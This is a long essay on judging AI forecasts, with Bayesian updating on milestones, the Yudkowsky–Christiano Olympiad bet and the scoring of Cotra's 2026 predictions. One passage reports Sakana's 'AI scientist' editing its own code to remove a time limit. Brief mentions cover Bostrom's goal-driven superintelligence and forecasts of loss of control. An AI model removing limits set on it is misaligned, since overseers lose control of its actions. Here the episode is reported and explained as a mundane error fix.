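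The consequences may also come late. A forecaster who believes this should give a date by which they will appear, since otherwise any delay can be put down to firms needing time to adopt AI. Patel rejects this explanation. He argues that skilled immigrants start contributing to the economy almost at once, and that an AI that was really like a person would be even easier to hire, since it could read a company's files in minutes. A reader of *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* replied that AI may learn jobs differently from people. Thousands of copies could gather experience and arrange their own training, and together learn faster than people even if each copy learns slowly.

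By this rule, Patel revised honestly. He admitted that the old expectation had failed and published a new standard with a number in it. He also made a falsifiable forecast of his own next revision. He expects that by 2030 AI will learn much better on the job and earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but will not have automated all knowledge work, so he will again be saying that something is missing.

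Gary Marcus, who co-wrote a reply to the *Nature* comment, is a mixed case. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but says AGI has not arrived, because AGI wouldn't have needed Alpöge's guidance. He and his co-authors had already listed dependence on people as a shortcoming, so this requirement is not new.

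Other items on their list now need revising. They had dismissed AI's earlier solutions of Erdős problems as mainly a rapid search through existing techniques. But *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, and Moshkovitz wrote that the Unique Games proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". These objections have become much weaker, though one can still maintain that AI is not yet general.

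Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede responded to the Riemann result with a new definition of proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof should be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. Philosophers have worried about this since 1976, when a computer helped prove the four colour theorem, and mathematicians have good reason to want more than 17 million lines of code. But a forecaster who wrote in 2020 that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly have accepted an argument that several independent programs had checked. We can add "AI explains the proof to mathematicians" as a new milestone and still count the old one as reached.

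### What a short description hides

The earlier self sees only the news that someone chooses to send back. "AI settles hundreds of open problems" sounds less impressive once we add that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in October. If 372 is the right count, the model made progress on only about 9% of them, though that is still astonishing by the standards of 2020.

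Yudkowsky thinks the Riemann hypothesis escapes this objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his argument that people could once suspect AI of solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, whereas this problem was the one most often named in advance as a warning sign. Naming the problem in advance does remove that kind of selection. But in the best-known example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an AI told to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing material. That story is about the danger of giving a superintelligent AI a goal, and it doesn't imply that an AI must be superintelligent to find the proof.

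Missing context can also make an event look more alarming than it was. In 2024, the Japanese company Sakana reported that its "AI scientist" had edited its own code to remove a time limit. To someone in 2010, this would have sounded like the start of a machine rebellion. Alexander quotes Jimmy Koppel, who had looked into the details and explained that the coding tool shows a language model an error and asks for a fix. In this case the program had run out of time, so the model removed the limit.

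The hardest thing to convey to the earlier self is how uneven AI's abilities are. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell observes that a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar ones, but that this isn't true of AI. She describes a study in which researchers added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. One problem asked how many kiwis Oliver had picked over three days, and mentioned that five of them were smaller than average. Every model that the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse with the added details. Newer models may not make this mistake, but the earlier self would never think to ask about it. If told that a machine can prove the Riemann hypothesis, they would picture a mathematician and assume it could also do arithmetic, keep an appointment and notice when a task was beyond its abilities.

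Longer descriptions help only if the forecaster doesn't choose the extra details to support a verdict. Before looking at any results, the forecaster could pick ten tasks at random from a list of ordinary office tasks, then report how AI did on all ten alongside the headline.

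## How far should an early, late or missed milestone move a forecast?

When a milestone happens in a form the forecaster would have accepted beforehand, they should decide how much to change their mind by comparing how probable the news was if their view is right with how probable it was if a rival view is right.

Bayes' theorem turns this into a calculation. Call the two views A and B, and the news E. The theorem gives the probability of A after the news:

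P(A | E) = P(A) × P(E | A) / P(E)

Here P(A) is the probability of A before the news, and P(E | A) is the probability of the news if A is right. The same equation holds for B. Dividing one by the other removes P(E), which is hard to estimate:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio. Odds of 1 mean that A and B are equally probable. If one of the two must be right, odds of 2 mean that A is 67% likely.

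### The Olympiad forecasts

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and another AI safety researcher, Paul Christiano, looked for an event that they would forecast differently. They found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the best school students from each country attempt six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each.

Yudkowsky gave AI an "at least 16%" chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by the end of 2025. Christiano began with 1% for 2024 and less than 4% for the end of 2025. He raised his estimate to 8% after looking through ten years of old problems and seeing that four solved problems are sometimes enough for gold. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) then set the terms that an AI built before the contest had to earn gold under the human time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025.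 He treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%.

In July 2025, an AI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that Google DeepMind's model had solved five of the six problems within the time limit. The contest's coordinators gave it 35 points out of 42. OpenAI also announced a gold-level result. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the company's model had no tools or internet access. Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet.

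The likelihood ratio is 0.16 / 0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. An observer who had thought the two men equally likely to have the better view goes from odds of 1:1 to 2:1 on Yudkowsky, or from 50% to 67%. One who had given Yudkowsky a 20% chance goes from 1:4 to 1:2, or to 33%.

The calculation compares only the views we put into it. Yudkowsky did better than Christiano, with a Brier score of 0.71 against 0.85 (lower is better), but he had still thought gold unlikely. One reader of Christiano's post had put the chance of gold at 30%. If the observer had trusted all three equally before the result, Christiano would now have 15% of the observer's trust, Yudkowsky 30% and the reader 56%.

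### What if no AI had won gold?

If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned some credit, but much less than Yudkowsky earned from the win. Christiano had given "no gold" 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1. The undecided observer's probability that Yudkowsky was right would have fallen from 50% to 47.7%. In bits, where one bit is a factor of two, Christiano counted one bit for Yudkowsky if an AI won gold and an eighth of a bit for himself if none did.

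Before the contest, the observer should expect these two movements to cancel out. They give gold a 12% chance, the average of 16% and 8%:

0.12 × 16.7 points up − 0.88 × 2.3 points down = 0

Anyone who expects next year's news, on average, to make them believe in faster progress should already believe in it.

A forecaster can also use the rule to check whether a promised update makes sense. Christiano said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If he gave gold an 8% chance, its absence should have lowered his 25% to 23.7%, since 0.08 × 40 + 0.92 × 23.7 = 25. It is a mistake to promise a big increase if something happens but no decrease if it doesn't.

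The arrival of a milestone that both sides expect should barely move a forecast. If one view gives it a 95% chance and the other 90%, the likelihood ratio is 1.06. But if it fails to arrive, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.05 = 2 in favour of the more doubtful view, as large as the effect of the gold medal. Predictions that both sides expect to come true are therefore worth checking after their deadlines.

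### How much does the date matter?

So far a milestone has either happened or not, but the date carries information too. Take the sceptic and the believer who gave 10% and 80% to a METR time horizon of 160 hours by the end of 2027. Suppose they also say when they expect it:

| When it happens | Believer | Sceptic | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the believer's view, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
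| By mid-2027 | 30% | 2% | 15 | 94% |
| Second half of 2027 | 50% | 8% | 6.25 | 86% |
| During 2028 | 15% | 10% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Later or never | 5% | 80% | 0.06 | 6% |

An early result is stronger evidence than one that just meets the deadline, because the sceptic thought it much less likely. The lack of a result is also evidence, even before the deadline. If the milestone hasn't been reached by mid-2027, the observer's confidence in the believer's forecast should already have fallen from 50% to 42%, since the believer gave a 70% chance of no result by then and the sceptic gave 98%.

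The late milestone is the odd case. When the deadline passes, the observer falls to 18%. If the milestone then arrives in 2028, they should go back up to 60%, even though the believer has lost the bet. "Right but early" is sometimes a fair defence, and the table shows how much it is worth, but only to someone who wrote down probabilities for the later dates beforehand. (Graders of whole scenarios often use a shortcut and stretch the remaining timeline by the pace so far, which assumes that the pace will continue.)

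### What the gold medal left open

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about much more than mathematics, including economic growth, on which the medal provides no direct evidence. Christiano gave a 25% chance to four consecutive years of automation-driven economic growth above 10% before 2045, and Yudkowsky thought such growth much less likely to come before the end of the world as we know it.

Christiano had said beforehand that he would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff" from 30% to 50%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2.3. In a hard takeoff, AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it very quickly. But he also said he would learn little from the result about whether progress is smooth in areas where many people compete, because few people had worked on theorem proving and there was no trend to extrapolate.

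The factor of two also compares only the numbers that two people gave after a few hours' thought, while the update should depend on how likely gold was under each general picture of AI. Someone who shared Christiano's picture could easily have said 14%, and the ratio would then be only 16 / 14, which takes the observer from 50% to 53%. One commenter thought the factor should be about 1.05 instead of 2. Christiano largely agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

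Christiano also made a second, less remembered forecast, giving a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four years. He defined the hardest problem as problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case it was problem 3. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6, but that problem was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest, and AlphaProof didn't solve it. In 2025, problem 6 was combinatorics and no AI solved it. Christiano was apparently right, but he gets no credit against Yudkowsky, who never gave a number of his own.

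How surprising the gold was also depends on how fully we describe it. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025) gave a 5% chance that a language model would find a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, usually the two hardest. It said solving either problem would at the very least be a leap forward in writing proofs. Google's and OpenAI's models then both solved problem 3. Yet in August, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) called the result incremental.

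There is a good reason for this, even though it looks like moving the goalposts. The coach of the US team rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems, and he gave that year's problem 3 only 25, while the hardest problems get 50. Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 in May. Problem 6 was rated 50, and no system solved it. So the contest had no problem in the range that could have shown something new. Epoch AI had warned in June or July that the meaning of a medal would depend on the problems, but its 5% forecast did not include that condition. A better forecast would have named a difficulty rating instead of a problem number.

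### Can news you already know change your mind?

Suppose a forecaster notices in December 2026 that they never changed their forecast after the gold medal, and wants to do so now. This is retrospective updating, and a famous problem in philosophy seems to rule it out.

*Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (Glymour, 1980) raised what philosophers now call the problem of old evidence. A forecaster who already knows that an AI won a gold medal gives that news a probability of 1 under every view of AI. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the medal can't support any view over another.

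Scientists often test new theories against old evidence. Mercury's closest point to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, and by 1915 astronomers had known for half a century that the older theory of gravity couldn't explain all of this movement. *Putting on the Garber Style?* (Howson 2017) gives the unexplained part as 45 arcseconds per century, with an error of 5 (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). That year, Einstein found that general relativity predicted 43. Physicists took this as powerful support for the theory, and it would be strange to dismiss it because the movement was already known.

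The usual reply is to ask how likely the news would have seemed if we had not known it. If we had not known how Mercury moves, we would have thought its motion practically certain under general relativity and extremely unlikely under the older theory, so the likelihood ratio is huge. Our forecaster should likewise ask what chance they would have given a gold medal under each view if they had not heard about it.

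Philosophers have three main objections to this reply. One is Howson's, who defended the reply in earlier work but came to think it inconsistent for anyone who treats probabilities as a person's actual beliefs, because someone who believes the news can't also give it a probability of 8%. Howson instead treats a probability as a relation between a claim and a stated body of information. We can then leave the medal out of that information without pretending that we have forgotten it.

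The practical objection is harder to answer. Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"*, points out that we can't delete just one fact, because we believe other things as a result of it, such as the results of follow-up experiments. We would have to return to what we believed before the discovery or invent a history in which nobody made it. A forecaster who tries to forget the gold medal may also have to forget its effect on other people's forecasts, which they have since read.

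Pregel mainly objects that the reply answers the wrong question. Einstein already knew about Mercury's orbit, and his confidence rose when he found that his theory explained it. Garber (1983) had therefore suggested dropping the assumption that people know everything their theories imply, so that they can learn an implication and update on it. Howson objects that this makes a logical fact the evidence for general relativity, when physicists plainly took the evidence to be Mercury's orbit. Eva and Hartmann, in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, say that philosophers have proposed many solutions and regard none as definitive.

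AI forecasters who recorded their probabilities before a milestone can look up how likely they thought it was before they knew the outcome. The rival views of AI already existed in February 2022, and Christiano's post contains the probabilities. Going back to before the evidence was known helps less with Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit, because nobody had thought of general relativity when astronomers discovered the anomaly in 1859.

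Retrospective updating and the earlier-self test both go back to the person who had not heard the news, but in retrospective updating the forecaster estimates how surprised that person would have been under each view.

Without a record of the original probabilities, hindsight bias will usually make the update too small. The line Fischhoff and Beyth fitted for events that people believed had happened turns an original 8% into a remembered 57%, and 16% into 60%. The likelihood ratio then falls from 2 to 1.05, and a forecaster who relies on memory concludes that the medal should barely change their forecast. The fit is unreliable for such low probabilities, but the direction of the bias is clear.

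Sometimes a forecaster does learn an implication late, as Garber suggested. Someone might have believed for years that language models only repeat their training data, and realise only in 2026 that this implied gold on new problems was very unlikely. They should update now and note that the news is from 2025, so that nobody thinks progress has just accelerated.

### Ten benchmarks with one cause

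A forecaster who goes back over old news can easily count it twice. In July 2024, a year before the gold, DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that an AI had to reach silver first, and that the two views gave these probabilities:

| | Yudkowsky's view | Christiano's view | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 32% | 20% | 1.6 |
| Gold, once there has been a silver | 50% | 40% | 1.25 |
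| Both | 16% | 8% | 2 |

An observer who started at 50% should be at 62% after the silver and 67% after the gold. If they apply the full factor of two to the gold because those were the numbers in the bet, they end up at 76%. The silver had already used up part of the surprise. (These probabilities are invented, and Christiano had said that a silver would not move him at all.)

Benchmarks have the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the fast view gives a record score on a benchmark a 60% chance this year and the slow view gives it 30%. If ten such records were independent under each view, we could multiply their likelihood ratios to get 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which would take an undecided observer to 99.9% confidence in the fast view. In practice, one new training method can raise all ten scores, so we can't simply multiply the ratios.

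Now suppose that everything depends on whether such a method appears this year. The fast view gives this 60% and the slow view 30%. If it appears, each benchmark has a 90% chance of a record, and if not, a 10% chance. One record then has this likelihood ratio:

(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.58 / 0.34 = 1.7

With ten records out of ten, the ratio is 2.0, and more benchmarks could not raise it. They would only make us more certain that the method appeared, and the probabilities the two views gave to that never differed by more than a factor of two. The observer's probability is 63% after one record and 67% after ten.

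At the Olympiad, Google, OpenAI and Harmonic, whose system writes formal proofs, all solved the same five problems and failed on the sixth. Three successes show that gold wasn't one company's luck. But they are much weaker evidence of AI's mathematical ability than successes in three separate contests would be, because all three systems benefited from the same easy set of problems.

### Which milestones do we hear about?

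A forecaster who never counts anything twice can still go wrong by counting only the milestones they happen to notice. Imagine 20 milestones, each with a date by which it had a 50% chance of happening. If the forecasts are good, about ten will arrive in time. Suppose ten do, and the news covers nine of them but only three of the ten missed dates. The forecaster hears about 12 milestones, nine of them early, and concludes that AI is moving faster than predicted when it is actually on schedule.

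Companies also choose which results to publish. Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold in 2025 if Google released a result, a condition it added because Google might release only an impressive one. Google then announced gold for Gemini and gave no score for AlphaProof. We can't tell whether AlphaProof did badly or Google didn't enter it, so the missing score is weak evidence.

The choice of question can also mislead. In a note on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, Christiano wrote before the 2025 contest that Yudkowsky had picked the subject on which they disagreed most. When a rival picks one of many forecasts to test, it is likely to be one of the worst, so a miss on it is weaker evidence about the others. But Christiano acknowledged that progress in mathematics really had been near the 90th percentile of what he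 expected.

To avoid counting only the milestones that people still mention, a forecaster can check every milestone on a list written in advance. In 2022, just after language models had done far better than forecasters expected on two tests, MATH and MMLU, one forecaster pointed out that an earlier analysis of AI questions on the site Metaculus had found weak evidence that users expected more progress than occurred.

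### When every surprise points the same way

Still, some forecasters do check the whole list and find that AI keeps progressing faster than they predicted. Should they move their forecast further than the individual updates require?

Forecasters who updated properly on each surprise don't need to adjust for those surprises again, because the forecast already includes them. But a run of surprises is also evidence about the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that they are systematically too cautious, so that events they call 20% likely really happen half the time. They then give four events a 20% chance each, and all four happen. If the events are independent, the likelihood ratio for "too cautious" is (0.5 / 0.2)⁴, or about 39, which raises the probability that they are too cautious from 10% to 81%. The next time they would have said 20%, they should say 44%.

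If all four events had the same cause, the ratio is only 2.5, so the 10% becomes 22% and the next 20% should become 27%. The extra shift can be large, but most of it disappears if the events shared a cause.

A check for bias should also measure how far a forecast moved, not just count how often it moved in each direction. If the forecaster is unbiased, the total movement, up and down, should average out to zero. Anyone who gives a small chance to a dramatic event will usually make small downward revisions as each year passes without it, and occasionally a large upward one. Five small downward revisions in a row therefore don't show that the forecaster is biased.

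Alex Irpan, a machine learning researcher, left an unusually clear record of such a revision. In August 2020 he published his probabilities for AGI, which he defined as AI that matches or exceeds humans in at least 95% of economically valuable work. He gave it a 10% chance by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2070. In 2024 he moved the 10% date from 2035 to 2028 and gave a 25% chance by 2035, but kept the 50% and 90% dates the same.

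In 2020, Irpan considered whether making models larger would be enough to reach AGI or whether the field would run into limits and need new ideas. He also wrote the most convincing story he could in which AGI came soon. In it, somebody builds a useful app on a large language model, customers pay for it, the money buys more computing power, and researchers focus on the few methods that keep improving with scale. He thought this was unlikely because so many things had to go right. He later wrote that by 2024, everything he had thought unlikely had come true.

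Each of these four surprises made the next one likelier, so Irpan was reasonable to revise his forecast only moderately. His odds of AGI by 2035 tripled, from 1/9 to 1/3.

Irpan's reason for leaving the 2045 date unchanged is less obvious. Suppose that if scaling is enough, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 and an 80% chance by 2045. Suppose that if scaling isn't enough, those chances are 0% and 42.5%. A 20% chance that scaling is enough then gives Irpan's 2020 numbers, 10% by 2035 and 50% by 2045. Raising that chance to 50% gives his new 25% by 2035, but also 61% by 2045. To keep the 2045 figure at 50%, he would have had to become much more pessimistic about the case where scaling isn't enough, lowering its chance of AGI by 2045 from 42.5% to 20%.

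Irpan wrote that AGI would "take a while" if scaling stopped, so he may have believed this. But he didn't say that he had become more pessimistic about that case since 2020. Or he may have updated the near dates and left the median alone out of habit. He published both sets of numbers with his reasons, so readers can at least see what to question.

His 2024 numbers also imply that he should revise his forecast again if AGI doesn't arrive by 2028. Unless he learns something else in the meantime, his probability of AGI by 2035 should then fall from 25% to about 17%, and his probability of AGI by 2045 from 50% to about 44%.

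## What does a complete test look like, from forecast to scoring?

Within eight months, Ajeya Cotra published her forecasts for 2026, publicly revised one and scored ten others. Her January 14 list included the 24-hour time horizon, ten tasks for AI and four extreme outcomes.

She had already scored one set of forecasts, which she made in December 2024 for the end of 2025. They were somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on AI companies' revenue, so her record gave no reason to assume that she always underestimates what AI can do.

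### The January forecasts

The longest time horizon METR had measured by then was 4 hours 49 minutes, and the trend since 2019 pointed to just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster. Her median required the horizon to double every 5.7 months from the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

Cotra named two tasks in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do the easier one by December 31, and about a 20% chance for the harder one. She was fairly sure that AI could do none of the ten tasks in January.

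| Area | About 80% | About 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon, or a game about as hard, as well as a typical ten-year-old | Win as often as a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a new card-based video game |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Organise an ordinary wedding for 100 guests |
| Video | Turn one paragraph into a four-minute video with a fairly coherent plot and no glaring visual errors | Turn one paragraph into a film of over ten minutes that Cotra can't easily tell from festival entries |
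| Game design | Turn one paragraph into a two-hour visual novel (a simple story game with choices) as good as the worst that people buy | Turn one paragraph into a ten-hour text adventure, or a visual novel, as good as or better than a named favourite of hers |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference could publish |

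If her probabilities were right, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Pairing the tasks also gives a rough measure of progress in each area. If AI that can do the harder task can always do the easier one, her probabilities imply a 20% chance that it does both, a 60% chance that it does only the easier one, and a 20% chance that it does neither. Across the five areas, we should therefore expect AI to do both tasks in one, only the easier task in three, and neither in one.

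Her conditions covered some parts of a milestone. The AI could spend about as much on computing as a person would charge for the same work. If a task was hard to test directly, she would rely on friends who understand current AI well. But she didn't say whether somebody had to demonstrate the feat or it was enough that AI could probably do it.

### The March revision

The time horizon forecast looked doubtful within weeks. In February, *ai 157 burn the boats* reported METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, 14.5 hours (later revised to about 12), and said it "mostly invalidates" forecasts such as Cotra's.

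In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, Cotra (2026) raised her guess to over 100 hours. Going from 12 hours in February to 24 in December would be only one doubling in almost 11 months, slower than the trend since 2019.

Cotra also had a reason to expect faster growth at longer horizons. A one-hour task, such as fixing a single bug, is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project usually breaks into shorter pieces. If every long project could be split this way, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the shorter tasks. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. But the possibility made the end-of-year figure very hard to bound.

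So far, the January forecast has been more accurate than the March revision. The horizon in November was roughly 40 hours. Her January median was too low by a factor of 1.7, and her March guess was too high by a factor of 2.5.

The February estimate may have been too high. At the rate Faisal gives, a doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would have grown from Opus 4.5's level to under eight hours by early February. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored only 6.5 hours that month, though METR said technical problems might have lowered its score. Cotra's forecast was about the longest horizon of any model, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate. METR also added new tasks before November, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

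The record could still rise before the year ends. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and called it a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks whose results are easy to check.

### What had AI done by August?

In *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra (2026) reviewed all ten tasks as of August 13. She calls a prediction "falsified" when AI has done the task, because she is scoring the claim that AI can't do it. This is confusing for the five easier tasks, where "falsified" means that the outcome she thought likely has happened.

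**Clear successes.** Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May, but took months. In June, Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play, which Cotra thought was not far from what a ten-year-old would need. By the estimates she uses, a child's brain does as much computing in one second as a leading model does in producing 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words), so Fable would have had to produce 450 million tokens to match the child's computing over 50 hours. The comparison leaves out everything Fable learned in training, which may have included guides to the game, but Cotra's conditions ruled out such guides only for Slay the Spire 2.

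Several AI systems scored 42 out of 42 at the Olympiad in Shanghai in July. A perfect score meets the milestone whichever problem was the hardest, so we don't need the elaborate rule Christiano used to decide that.

The visual novel was probably a success. People were selling games they advertised as made almost entirely with AI. Cotra suspected most had taken more human work than writing one paragraph, but she thought AI could meet her strict conditions with good supporting software.

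**Clear misses.** Nobody had shown AI organising a wedding, and Cotra thought she would have heard about it because companies had a strong incentive to sell this. AI had not made a game as good as her favourites. A system built specially to play Slay the Spire 2 won six of ten runs at the basic difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one, far below a top player. The festival-quality film hadn't appeared either, though she wouldn't have been very surprised to see it by December.

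The card-game forecast shows why it matters to record a forecast's exact wording. Cotra's August post quotes a condition that the top player has had 50 hours of practice, but a reposted copy of the January forecast doesn't mention 50 hours. AI failed under both versions, though the difference could have decided the result in a closer case.

**Doubtful cases.** AI seemed to have every ability needed to organise a birthday party, but Cotra could find no example of it organising one from start to finish. She wrote that it perhaps could, but only with more setup and spending than anyone wants to put into a child's party. Her January conditions partly resolve this, because the expense doesn't count against the AI if it costs no more than a human party planner, even if no parent would pay that much.

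Several companies seemed to offer the four-minute video. But the best examples she could find were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around, with much less to keep coherent.

The mathematics paper was doubtful for a different reason. AI had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples, and Cotra at first thought this task was clearly done. When she said so on X, several people replied that AI couldn't explain its research well enough to write the paper. She concluded that AI had beaten the prediction "in spirit", since in January she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics.

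That is an earlier-self test, and it relies on her memory of what she meant seven months before. In the January text, the task is to produce a paper, which includes the writing. It is safest to score the task both ways, so readers can see how much the score depends on her memory.

### AI models as graders

Cotra delegated much of the scoring to Fable and to OpenAI's Sol. Fable was the more generous grader. It thought an AI had probably organised a birthday party that nobody documented, while Sol thought the task was probably not done. Fable also initially judged that AI had made the four-minute video. Two cases are too few to show a general bias, but Fable was in an odd position as a grader because its own Pokémon game was one of the results.

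Cotra's handling of the video is a good model for using such graders. She asked them for the best specific examples, and the apparent success shrank to the fish. She also published her conversations with both models, so readers can check what she asked. (Sol used its "Instant" setting for part of the conversation because of a payment problem, which makes the grading harder to repeat.)

AI graders are also least trustworthy on the doubtful cases. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether a plot is "somewhat-coherent" is a different task, but a computer can't check that answer either.

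### The provisional score in December

By December, AI appears to have met the forecast's milestone for a mathematics paper. Editors at a top journal would want to publish OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, even if they demanded a complete rewrite.

For the other tasks, later evidence is indirect, so the August verdicts stand in the provisional score, with the party and the video counted as not done. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models tried real tasks from the research group Epoch AI and none met the group's standard for an employee. This gives some reason for caution about the party and the wedding.

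A task adds 0.04 to the total if it went the way Cotra thought likelier and 0.64 if it didn't. Averaged over ten tasks, each surprise therefore raises the Brier score by 0.06:

Brier score = 0.04 + 0.06 × number of surprises

If her probabilities were exactly right, she should expect two surprises and a score of 0.16. Her actual score depends on the doubtful cases:

| Verdict on the doubtful cases | Surprises | Brier score |
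|---|---|---|
| Paper done, party and video not done (provisional verdict) | 3 | 0.22 |
| None of the three done | 2 | 0.16 |
| Paper done, and either the party or the video | 2 | 0.16 |
| All three done | 1 | 0.10 |
| Party and video done, paper not done | 0 | 0.04 |

If we require a documented example of a visual novel made from one paragraph, that forecast becomes a fourth surprise beside the provisional three. The score then rises to 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Reasonable graders could therefore look at the same year and call these forecasts either excellent or worse than answering 50% every time.

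The provisional 0.22 is not a sign of bad calibration. Even if all of Cotra's probabilities were right and the tasks were independent, three or more surprises would happen about 32% of the time. She expected AI to do four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones, and it has done three and one. It did both tasks in one area, only the easier task in two areas, and neither task in two. This is close to the split expected from her probabilities, which is both tasks in one area, only the easier task in three, and neither in one.

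The video pair was a weak part of the design. Any AI that can make the film can also make the short video, so giving the film 20% and the video 80% implies that an AI able to make the video has only a 25% chance of being able to make the film. In August, Cotra thought most of the difficulty might lie in making a coherent four-minute scene, in which case that chance should be much higher. She decided she had set the two thresholds too close together. If both arrive in the last weeks of December, her score will stay at 0.22, because an equally large miss on the film will replace the miss on the video.

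### Did the milestones come early?

In August, Cotra judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, a pace multiplier of 1.3 to 1.5. At that pace, AI had made as much progress in the seven months to mid-August as she had expected it to make by between mid-October and late November. Mathematics was well ahead of her forecast, games were a bit ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on schedule.

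This was her overall impression, but a simple count gives a similar answer. She expected AI to do five of the ten tasks by December 31. At an even pace, AI would have done three by mid-August, when 60% of the time had passed. It had done four, counting the visual novel and the paper, so it was about a third ahead of her forecast.

The same count is less impressive now, because we should expect 4.6 tasks by early December and the count is still four on the provisional verdicts. AI may have passed the party or the video task without anyone documenting it. But even in August, one more or one fewer success would have changed the pace a great deal. And the Olympiad takes place in July, so AI could not have passed that task early.

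The measured trends stayed well ahead of Cotra's forecast. She had expected the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to rise from 154 to 169 over the year, but Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11. Measured from the models that held the records in November 2025, both the index and the time horizon (in doublings) have grown about 1.5 times as fast as her January medians implied.

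The difference between these trends and the ten tasks makes sense if AI improves fastest where success is easy to check. Newsroom America describes the same pattern in METR's November tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Cotra picked her ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which she thinks makes them easier for AI than most work. If she is right, even results on the ten tasks overstate how close AI is to doing work that is harder to specify.

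### Why she didn't simply raise the extreme forecasts

In January, Cotra also gave probabilities for four extreme outcomes by the end of 2026:

- 10% that AI research would be almost fully automated. The test was that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%.
- 5% for AI that outperforms the world's best expert in every field, at similar cost.
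- 2.5% for AI that could survive and keep growing if all humans died.
- 0.5% for an unrecoverable loss of control over AI.

In August, Cotra said she didn't think she should mechanically raise all four, even if AI is reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster. She mentioned the bias towards easily specified tasks, and also that several people whose views she respects had told her in January that her extreme forecasts were probably too high. In March the 10% had felt about right to her again, so faster progress had roughly offset their advice.

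Bayes' theorem supports her caution. Suppose that an AI able to automate AI research would have a 95% chance of being able to play Pokémon like a ten-year-old (the 95% is invented). Cotra gave Pokémon an 80% chance overall, so the success should raise her 10% only slightly:

0.10 × 0.95 / 0.80 = 11.9%

Failure on one of the easier tasks would matter much more. If the same 95% applied to the birthday party, and AI definitely couldn't organise one by December 31, the 10% should fall to 2.5%. In practice the fall should be smaller, because AI might automate research while remaining bad at organising parties. Still, the birthday party needs a more careful verdict than Cotra's "unclear".

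The outcome Cotra gave a 10% chance in January now looks very unlikely by December 31. Based on observations from September, METR judged it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. But the evidence on the speed of research has become more alarming. After METR reported in November that progress at Anthropic had probably doubled, Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She could therefore reasonably become more worried about 2027 even if the outcome doesn't happen by the deadline.

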